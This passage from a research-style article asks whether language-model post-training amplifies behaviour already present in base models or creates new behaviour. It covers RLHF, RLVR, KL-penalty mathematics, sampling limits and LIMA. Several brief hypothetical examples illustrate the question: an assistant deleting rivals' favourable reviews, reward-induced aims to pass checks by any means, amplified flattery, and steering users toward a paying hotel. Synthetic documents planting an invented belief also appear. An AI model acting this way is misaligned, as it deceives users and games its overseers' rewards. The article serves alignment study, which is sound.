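# Does post-training amplify what a language model already has, or create something new?

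## What post-training is and what "already present" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it generates a passage by repeatedly selecting a token using these probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text. This phase is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Post-training is all later training, which developers use to make the model answer questions, follow instructions, reason through problems and behave as they intend.

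Researchers disagree about whether post-training mostly raises the frequency of behaviour that the base model already produces at a practical rate, or also creates behaviour that the base model would not produce in any practical number of attempts. The literature calls the first effect amplification, elicitation or sharpening. The answer could be different for traits and aims than for skills such as mathematics.

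### The training stages

In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token in a text more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering ("midtraining"), and then on another 50 or 100 billion to teach them to handle long documents. The larger model took about 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on these stages and 9 on post-training.

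A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation is useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, writes "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both outputs contain the right answer, but they differ in form.

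Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in changing that form. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. According to Lambert, SFT mainly teaches the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. SFT only gives the model tokens to copy, whereas RLHF gives feedback on whole responses, including what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

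Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known numerical answer or a set of software tests. The model produces many complete responses, called rollouts, and training reinforces those that pass, without anyone supplying a worked solution. If no rollout ever passes, there is no successful response to reinforce, which is why much of the debate concerns what a model can produce before training starts.

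Distillation trains a model on responses written by a stronger model, the teacher. The loss function may be the same as in ordinary SFT, but the responses come from a model with different abilities, so a gain after distillation can come from the teacher. Developers also use distillation between their own training stages. For example, Lambert lists the pipeline of GLM-5, a model from February 2026, as SFT followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agentic tasks and for general behaviour, with cross-stage distillation.

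Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) looks more like extra pretraining. Developers have a model write many articles, reports or forum posts that state or imply a chosen claim, then train on these documents by next-token prediction. For instance, they might generate hundreds of news stories that mention an invented trade treaty, then test whether the trained model treats the treaty as real. The documents need not include any examples of an assistant answering questions.

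The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning) into Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, and they count midtraining as part of making the base model. Lambert counts it as a post-training technique. By the Olmo team's definition, a style of reasoning that reinforcement learning later amplifies may have been "already present" only because the developers added it a few days earlier. Ettinger and colleagues also note that the leading open RLVR experiments start from models whose developers have not disclosed their pretraining or midtraining data, so outsiders often cannot tell where such a behaviour came from.

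### Capability, disposition and objective

A capability is something a model can do with some feasible prompt or number of attempts. A model that finds the security flaw in a program once in fifty tries has the capability, though it is too unreliable to be a good tool.

A disposition is what a model tends to do across a range of situations. For example, some models tend to agree with a user's mistaken claims, whether the subject is medicine, history or the user's own essay. Showing this requires measuring how often a model does it across many varied prompts. A single such reply is weak evidence, since nearly any model can write one.

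An objective is an outcome that a model's behaviour is organised to bring about, including in situations it was not trained on. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one brand more often than it deserves. We can describe this as a disposition, without assuming an objective. If the retailer then gives the assistant a tool for editing product reviews, and it starts deleting favourable reviews of rival brands, which no training example rewarded, that is evidence of an objective, because the assistant is using a new means to bring about the same outcome.

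A finding about one of these does not apply to another without further argument. For example, a base model can portray a swindler's aims by writing convincing dialogue for him, but we can't infer from this whether any training would make the model pursue those aims itself.

### Sampling: can the base model produce it?

The most direct test of whether a behaviour is already present is to draw many responses from the base model and look for it. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

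pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt, at least one of 64 attempts succeeds about 47% of the time, and at least one of 256 succeeds about 92% of the time. Training that raises p from 0.01 to 0.9 would therefore greatly raise the model's single-attempt score without adding anything that repeated sampling could not already find.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so applying it to a benchmark average can mislead. If every problem has p = 0.01, the score at 256 attempts is about 92%. If half the problems have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0, the average single-attempt score is still 1%, but the score levels off near 50% by 256 attempts.

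Knowing that the base model could in principle write the answer is no substitute for sampling from it, because the model could in principle write any text. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that are all greater than zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero. Even an untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens gives any particular 200-token proof a probability of 10^−1000. If that counted as having the capability, the untrained network would already have it, and no training could create a new one.

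*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) replaces possibility with "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets. Some behaviours are common under ordinary sampling, some appear only over many samples, and others are hard to reach because they require a series of individually unlikely intermediate steps. Li and Liu define elicitation as reweighting behaviours within the accessible set, and creation as changing the set. This distinction doesn't depend on which training method is used. SFT on a stronger model's solutions may create a capability, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only elicit one.

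The drawback of this definition is that whether a solution counts as "present" depends on the sampling budget. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, notes that a solution which appears once in five attempts and one which appears once in 100,000 both count as amplification, although they pose very different problems for training. Absence is also harder to establish than presence. A thousand failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Successes can also come from luck. Random guessing on a four-option question gives a pass@16 of 99%, which is why Qu recommends reading a sample of the successful responses to check whether the reasoning is sound.

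The result also depends on which behaviour the experimenter samples for. Qu trained three small models on two simple operations on strings of digits until they carried out each one almost perfectly. On 150 problems that required combining the two, none of the models produced a correct solution in 64 samples per problem, so by this test they had each operation but not the combination. One of the three models did solve 6 of 2,000 other problems of the same kind, so the result also depended on which problems were tested.

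### Small changes: how much does it take to bring it out?

Another test is how much training the behaviour needs. If a few examples, or changes to a few parameters, produce a large improvement, the training data can hardly have contained the skill, so most of it must already have been in the network. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gain from fine-tuning.

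Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) quantify the idea in bits in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Before training on each example, they record the model's loss on it, which is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's current predictions. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples from each recorded loss and add up the differences. The total, called the excess description length, estimates how much generalisable information the model absorbed from the data.

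In an invented example, two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start at a loss of 1 bit per question, which is guessing, and finish at 0.1 bits. The first drops to 0.1 after ten examples, so its total excess over the final loss is 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, and its excess is about 450 bits. Their starting and final scores match, but the skill was presumably latent in the first model, while the data had to teach it to the second. *Bits That Count* reports that in many cases of elicitation, a few bits in a single example unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

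The inference has a gap, because a small amount of information can still be new if the thing learned is itself small. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule, and that learning the answer format causes a quick early improvement unrelated to acquiring the skill. They say the difference matters in practice because people with few resources may be able to bring out a dangerous capability that is latent, while having to teach the model that capability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

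### Internal representation: does the network encode it?

For the remaining test, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the network's internal activations. If the probe can separate right answers from wrong ones on questions outside its training data, the network encodes something about correctness, regardless of what it outputs.

A probe can give a different result from the sampling test. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer where it was missing, and used a probe to rank all the candidates. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The reference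 answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples, although the looser "Volvo" did. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with a score of 0.47, and "BMW" near the bottom, with 0.02.

For 7.2% of questions, on average, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though no correct answer, in any wording, appeared in 1,000 samples. Such a fact is absent by the sampling test but present by the probing test. RLVR with 1,000 rollouts on one of these questions would have had no correct answer to reward, whereas SFT could supply one.

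Probing has a weakness too, because the network must be given the right answer before the probe can score it, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Finding information in the activations also does not establish that the network uses it when generating text. These three models had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows that the tests can disagree, but not what the corresponding base models contained.

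### The elicitation view

Nathan Lambert, who has built post-training pipelines at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote the best-known general statement of the amplification view. His Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares it to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then gain more from months of adjustments than from the next chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when his team revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

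That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 13-point rise on nearly the same base would be expected whether post-training drew out latent ability or taught something new. Lambert's better argument is about efficiency. Developers once tried to teach models mathematics with as many as 14 million supervised examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems later did much better. So few problems could hardly have taught that much mathematics. Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills, but he thinks eliciting existing skills is far more efficient, and that it is usually safer to assume a skill appeared in the pretraining data. He also distances himself from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the stronger claim that alignment training mainly selects a format and style.

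Lambert has since narrowed the view. In the September 2026 version of his book, he says elicitation is likely to become the correct account "only when applying a lighter post-training recipe". His reason is the scale of post-training. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and that share has been growing in frontier models. More computation does not by itself prove that post-training creates something new, but it undercuts the efficiency argument, which depended on the input being small.

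### Why it matters for objectives

If post-training could only amplify, a trained model's objectives would have to be ones the base model already displays, chiefly the aims of the characters it can simulate. Researchers could then learn a good deal about what training might produce by studying the base model and its data. Developers could strengthen a good objective that was already there but could not add one that was missing. If post-training can create objectives, a reward could produce an aim that no character in the training text had, such as making an automatic check pass by any available means, and researchers could not foresee that aim by studying the base model.

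The three tests were designed for skills and facts, so they need adapting before they can settle this. A sampled response in which a character schemes for money passes the sampling test for writing about greed. Testing for greed as an objective requires sampling the model's behavior across many situations, to see whether the same outcome guides its choices even when the available means differ. Probing has a similar problem, because a network has to represent what a swindler wants in order to predict what the swindler will say next.

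## What the mathematics of training allows

A mathematical argument supports the amplification view. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the best possible result is that model with its responses reweighted. With or without this penalty, a response that is never sampled during training earns no reward. The argument is sound for a single problem in isolation. But a network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems it can already solve may change what it does on problems it can't.

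### The best model under a penalty

In RLHF, developers do not maximise reward alone. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from where it started. Take a single prompt, and let π₀(y) be the probability of response y before training and π(y) its probability afterwards. The usual measure of how far the model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from the trained model. It is zero if training changed nothing. If r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

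J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

To find the maximum, we define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), then dividing by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When we put that expression in place of the reward in J, the terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

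J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The unique optimum is therefore π\*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior, which training is meant to approximate. The mathematics is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to work that treats control problems as probabilistic inference.

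Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β = 0.1. The factor for a correct answer is then exp(10), or about 22,000. If correct answers start with a total probability of 1%, their weight becomes about 220, against 0.99 for everything else, so their new probability is 99.6%. If they start at 10^−12, the same factor raises them to only about one in 45 million, which is too rare to show up in practice.

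The same calculation applies to dispositions. If a reward model gives flattering replies an extra 0.3 points on average and β is again 0.1, the factor is exp(3), or about 20. Flattery that appeared in 5% of replies would appear in about half of them.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove that when answers are either right or wrong, this kind of reweighting stays closer to the starting model than any other way of reaching the same success rate. It multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so a method that accounted for nine in ten correct solutions before training still does afterwards. It also can't lower pass@k for any k, because it raises the chance of success on each attempt. Researchers often find that a trained model solves fewer problems than its starting model at large k. That loss must come from ways real training departs from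 this ideal.

### How much depends on β

The result for the 10^−12 behaviour depends on setting β = 0.1. Li and Liu, who derive the same optimum in the language of statistical physics, find that a rare response becomes more likely than a common one when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio of the common response's starting probability to the rare one's. For a ratio of 10^12, that logarithm is 27.6. With a reward advantage of 1, the rare response therefore becomes more likely once β falls below about 0.036, and at β = 0.03 its share at the optimum is 99.7%.

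Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimum does not depend on that model. Korbak and colleagues show that pure reward maximisation puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, however improbable it was before training. They consider this a defect because the model loses variety and fluency, and they stress that it would happen even if training could explore every possible response.

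Many RLVR experiments use no KL penalty, or a very weak one, so the penalty can't be what generally confines reinforcement learning to existing behaviour. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from where it started. But stopping early doesn't limit what a longer run could reach.

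### The sampling limit

A more general restriction is that training can reward only responses the model samples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same problem, often eight, and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If every response fails, each reward equals the average, so the problem contributes no learning signal. A KL penalty, if there is one, still applies, but it only pulls the model back towards its starting point.

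At a success rate of p = 0.01, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. That is enough for training, because a run can return to the problem many times. At p = 10^−12, even ten million rollouts have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a success.

Lowering the probability of all eight failed responses would not solve this problem, because the probability taken from them would spread over the model's other possible responses, nearly all of which are also wrong.

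The table combines the two calculations for a reward of 1. The middle columns give the share of correct answers at the optimum, and the last column gives the chance that a group of eight answers provides any training signal.

| Starting probability | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.03 | Chance of a success in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | almost 100% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | almost 100% | 8 in 100,000 |
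| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 45 million | 99.7% | 8 in a trillion |

In the bottom row, a weak penalty makes the rare behaviour optimal, but training would practically never find it. How to classify the middle row depends on the sampling budget. A person who drew 1,000 samples from the starting model would probably conclude that it could not solve the problem, but a long training run could find the occasional success and raise the rate to 18% or more. Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible when its success probability exceeds some threshold, and they accept that reweighting alone can raise a question's probability above it.

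Wu and colleagues calculate that even after 8,192 failures in a row, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. At that rate, GRPO would find a success in roughly one group out of 340.

Li and Liu describe the extreme case, in which neither the demonstrations nor the model's own samples ever contain the desired behaviour. Supervised training then has no examples of it to copy, and "sparse reward has nothing to bootstrap". They conclude only that the model would need something from outside, such as new data, search or tools, to learn it.

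### Training on one problem changes others

The derivation treats the probability of each response to each prompt as a number that training can set separately. Wu and colleagues state their result for one fixed question, then extend it to a set of questions by applying it to each independently. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the ideal posterior, in which case training can only approximate it.

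Training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt. Suppose a model sometimes makes mistakes when it carries a digit in addition. Rewarding correct sums of three-digit numbers will probably make it carry more reliably, and this will help with twenty-digit numbers too, even if none of its rollouts on a twenty-digit sum has ever been correct. So although the sampling limit means that a model gets no direct signal from a problem it never solves, it can still improve on that problem by training on easier ones that use the same skill.

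Shared parameters also mean that an update that helps with one problem may make the model worse at another. The guarantee that pass@k never falls therefore does not extend to real networks.

Shared parameters matter even more for objectives, because a model's objective is partly a matter of what it does in situations that training did not cover. The formula for the optimum covers only the prompts on which the model earned rewards. Two models could give identical answers on every training prompt, and so earn identical rewards, but pursue different outcomes elsewhere. The formula does not determine which model training will produce. That depends on how the network generalises, which has to be studied by experiment.

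### Chains of steps

Indirect learning could produce skills that look new. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance of a complete solution is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. Pass@256 is then about 0.15%, so a researcher who drew 256 samples would almost certainly record the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the probability of getting each step right to 0.9, the model solves the problem on a single attempt with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

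Each step went from fairly common to very common, which is plainly amplification. The complete solution went from practically absent to frequent.

Reinforcement learning on the ten-step problem alone would be very slow, because only about one in 21,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. On a one-step problem, 94% of groups would. If the training set includes short problems, the model can therefore improve at the individual steps first, and it starts to solve long problems once it is reliable enough at those steps.

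In the 10^−12 example, the solution could be a single very unlikely step, or it could be a chain of twelve steps that each succeed 10% of the time. If training on easier problems raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole chain succeeds 28% of the time. Both solutions start with the same probability, so we can't tell from that probability alone what training can reach.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) develop and test this argument. They call the shrinking product the "multiplicative barrier". In their five-step example, raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises that of the whole chain from 0.24% to 17%. They argue that reinforcement learning creates the ability to solve longer problems by amplifying single steps.

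For the test, they invented four systems of symbols, each with its own rules for combining two elements. In one, an element is a movement forwards or backwards, and its length is written in base 7 with the letters a to g. The model has to decode two movements, add them and encode the result. The others imitate the rotors of an Enigma machine, a Rubik's Cube and a knitting pattern. The team trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row, which had not appeared in training.

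Before training, the models failed many of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training on single operations alone, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some single-operation skills got worse, mostly in the Llama and Gemma models.

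This is good evidence that training on short problems can make longer ones solvable, but weaker evidence for creation in the strict sense, because 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. In the paper's five-step illustration, the starting rate of 0.24% would yield at least one success in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. The models had also already been through post-training before the experiment began, so they were not base models. Because the test required an exact match with the answer in a box, some of the improvement may have come from learning the notation rather than the operations.

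The independence assumption is also questionable. A model that misunderstands a rule will tend to make the same mistake at every step, so its successes will cluster, and multiplying the per-step probabilities will underestimate its chance of getting every step right. In other cases the product is too high, as it was for Qu's small models, which had mastered two operations on digits but could hardly ever combine them. Knowing which operation to apply, and when, is another skill with its own probability of success.

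### When reward finds the right combination

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study this further skill mathematically. They model reasoning as a series of choices from a fixed list of skills the model already has. In this setup, training only changes how likely the model is to choose each skill at each step, and never improves a skill or adds a new one. The reward depends only on whether the final answer passes the check.

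Their central quantity, the task-advantage ratio, is the probability of passing the check if the model chooses a given skill at a given step, divided by the probability of passing if it chooses something else. They prove that the expected update makes the choice more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. For example, if rollouts that convert units at the second step succeed 20% of the time and other rollouts succeed 10% of the time, the ratio is 2, and training will favour converting units at that point, even though most rollouts that do so still fail.

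If the correct skill has a clear advantage at every step throughout training, the model learns the full chain with high probability. The number of updates the theorem requires grows roughly with the square of the chain's length, so doubling the length about quadruples the training. The starting model's chance of picking the whole chain correctly, however, shrinks exponentially with the length. Training in this setting can't create any individual skill, but it can establish a combination of skills that the starting model would practically never produce.

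The theorem counts only updates, though, not the samples needed to make them. Barzilai and colleagues assume the algorithm keeps resampling each problem until a rollout passes. For the ten-step problem, with a success rate of 6 in a million, one passing rollout would take about 170,000 attempts, so the proof does not remove the sampling limit.

The limit is less severe if the model can recover from mistakes. Barzilai and colleagues analyse a case in which each wrong choice reduces the chance of passing by some factor, but not to zero. If each wrong choice halves that chance, our ten-step problem has a success rate of (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5)^10, or about 1.3%, and about one in ten groups of eight attempts contains a success. The advantage of a correct choice also stays the same however long the chain becomes. Barzilai and colleagues believe that ordinary reasoning problems are mostly like this,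 because language models often reach the right answer after a faulty step. But they did not measure the factor in a real model, and they leave open whether anyone can.

In their first example of failure, about half of all rollouts earn the reward. The model sees a row of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and has to multiply the numbers in certain positions without being told which positions. It goes along the row and chooses whether to include or skip each number. If it picks the wrong set, its answer is still right half the time by chance. The rollouts carry almost no information, because one correct choice helps only if all the others are also correct. For a row of 30 numbers, the advantage of a correct choice is about one part in 540 million. This difficulty is a known property of such problems, and the authors do not expect it to be typical of the reasoning tasks people give to language models.

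In their second example, the outcome depends on the starting model. The prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The check always accepts "1, 1", but accepts "2, 2" only after a prompt of 1, so "2, 2" is right half the time.

Suppose the model initially writes each digit as 1 with probability 0.2. If its first digit is 1, it passes only when the second is also 1, which happens 20% of the time. If its first digit is 2, it passes when the second is 2 and the prompt was 1, which happens 40% of the time. Training therefore reinforces 2. As the model writes 2 more often, the advantage of 2 grows, and the model ends up with a success rate of 50%. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the threshold is an initial probability of one third, above which the same training leads to a perfect score.

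Before training, the model in this example wrote the perfect answer 4% of the time, often enough for sampling to find it easily. Reinforcement learning still pushed that rate towards zero. Training therefore does not always amplify a behaviour that the starting model already has, even when the reward is accurate and the behaviour earns the highest reward available.

### Supervised training on outside text

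SFT avoids the sampling limit because its examples do not have to come from the model. According to Korbak and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a KL divergence averaged over the model's own responses, whereas SFT minimises one averaged over the texts in the training set. A teacher's proof in the training set therefore affects the update even if the student could never have written it.

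In supervised training, the loss on an example is −log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the text. The loss is 4.6 for a text at 1% and 27.6 for one at 10^−12, and an optimiser can reduce either. At each position, the gradient pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus the token's current probability, so an improbable token gets a stronger push than a likely one. Under reinforcement learning, the same improbable token would not appear in the rollouts, so it would get no push.

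The advantage comes from the source of the text, not the method. If developers sample a model's own solutions, keep the ones that pass a check and train on those with SFT, they face the same limit as with RLVR, because a problem with no correct sample adds no training example. Li and Liu argue that researchers often overlook this when they compare the two methods. An experiment that compares SFT on a stronger model's solutions with RLVR on the student's own attempts changes the source of information as well as the algorithm.

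Li and Liu also try to locate the boundary between elicitation and creation mathematically. They show that one can describe SFT as reweighting the starting model's responses, where each response's weight is its probability in the training data divided by its probability in the starting model. As the starting model's probability approaches zero, the weight grows without limit and the description breaks down. They take this as the point where creation begins. Because a real network never gives a text zero probability, their boundary is a matter of degree, like the sampling threshold.

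A model can memorise a demonstrated proof, and so give it a high probability, without being able to prove anything similar. Testing whether it has learned the underlying skill therefore requires new problems, as in a comparison by Wu and colleagues. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, one with SFT on written solutions and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the original model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the original on four of them.

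Reinforcement learning can also draw on outside information if developers change how the model produces its rollouts. Li and Liu's examples are search that keeps several partial solutions alive, rewards for correct intermediate steps, and tools. A model that runs its program and reads the error message may produce a correct second version that it would almost never have written directly. Training can then reinforce that version, because it has appeared in a rollout.

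## How little instruction data a base model needs

SFT can train a model on text it would never have written. But turning a base model into a passable assistant takes very little of that text, and in 2023 this finding became the best-known evidence for the amplification view.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (here, instruction tuning and RLHF) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text includes encyclopedia entries, forum arguments and exam answers. On this view, alignment only teaches the model which of these ways of writing suits an assistant, so a small set of examples should be enough.

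### One thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a model called LIMA from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, using only SFT. They trained it on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose varied prompts but kept the responses in a uniform style.

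Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, and on 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data did not improve the helpfulness score ChatGPT gave its responses.

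A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. LIMA was first trained without any conversations, and 15 of its 42 replies in test conversations were failures. After the team added 30 conversations and fine-tuned the base model again, only 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. The test used only 10 conversations, but 30 examples can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

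The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it seems. The 43% includes ties, and people preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of cases. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. When the request is for parenting advice or a recipe, people may also prefer the friendlier, better organised response without checking whether it is right.

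A high preference score is not good evidence of capability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same responses using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. On another task the judge did favour the more accurate model, so preference tests don't always mislead.

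### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) sought more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing base and post-trained models token by token. The post-trained model answered a question by choosing its most probable token at every position. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chosen token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

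Across 1,000 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share was similarly small for two other pairs of models. Most shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and the facts about its size were at unshifted positions. Llama 2 7B Chat and its base model differed most in the first few tokens of an answer and less as it went on.

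In this comparison, however, the base model always saw what the chat model had written so far, and a good opening makes the rest easier to predict. Lin and colleagues found that the base model answers fluently if its answer starts with "Thank you for asking! The". The comparison therefore shows that the base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would often start one.

The share of shifted tokens is also a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. In a 200-token response, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them may turn an answer into a refusal. Training could also make a travel assistant favour the hotel chain that pays its owner. If only the hotel's name changed in its recommendations, very few tokens would shift, even though the assistant would now serve a different interest.

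Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect without any training. They wrote a prompt of 1,011 tokens that described a helpful and responsible assistant and gave three sample exchanges. In one, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines and suggests better ways to handle the theft. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The base model Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with this prompt, slightly above the 4.67 of its official chat version. Mistral 7B with the prompt also scored higher than its official version (4.63 to 4.44), but the weaker Llama 2 7B scored lower than its own (4.33 to 4.47).

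A prompt changes no parameters, so the ability to follow it must already be in the network. For ordinary helpful conversation, this prompting result is stronger evidence than LIMA, although the grades share the weakness of other preference scores. The open models remained weak on coding and mathematics with or without training. Lin and colleagues accept that those tasks may need further training.

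### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra and colleagues examined tasks with answers that can be right or wrong. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, for one skill at a time: mathematics, coding, following instructions, or answering "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

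P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, so a model at 40% would reach about 50%. Accuracy kept improving beyond a few hundred examples, though the curve must flatten eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers to mathematics and multihop questions by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall as the training set grew.

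These results are evidence against the prediction that a small set of examples is enough, but weaker evidence against the claim about where capabilities come from. Training a model to reliably solve problems it already solves occasionally is still amplification, even if it takes 10,000 examples.

Their test of new knowledge is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff of Llama 3 8B's pretraining data, and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question was which artist had that song, and the multihop question was who the artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy first trained to answer multihop questions, using no news from after the cutoff. They gave both models the news either through SFT on the direct questions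 or in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of multihop questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Before the news | After SFT on the news | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Copy trained on multihop questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

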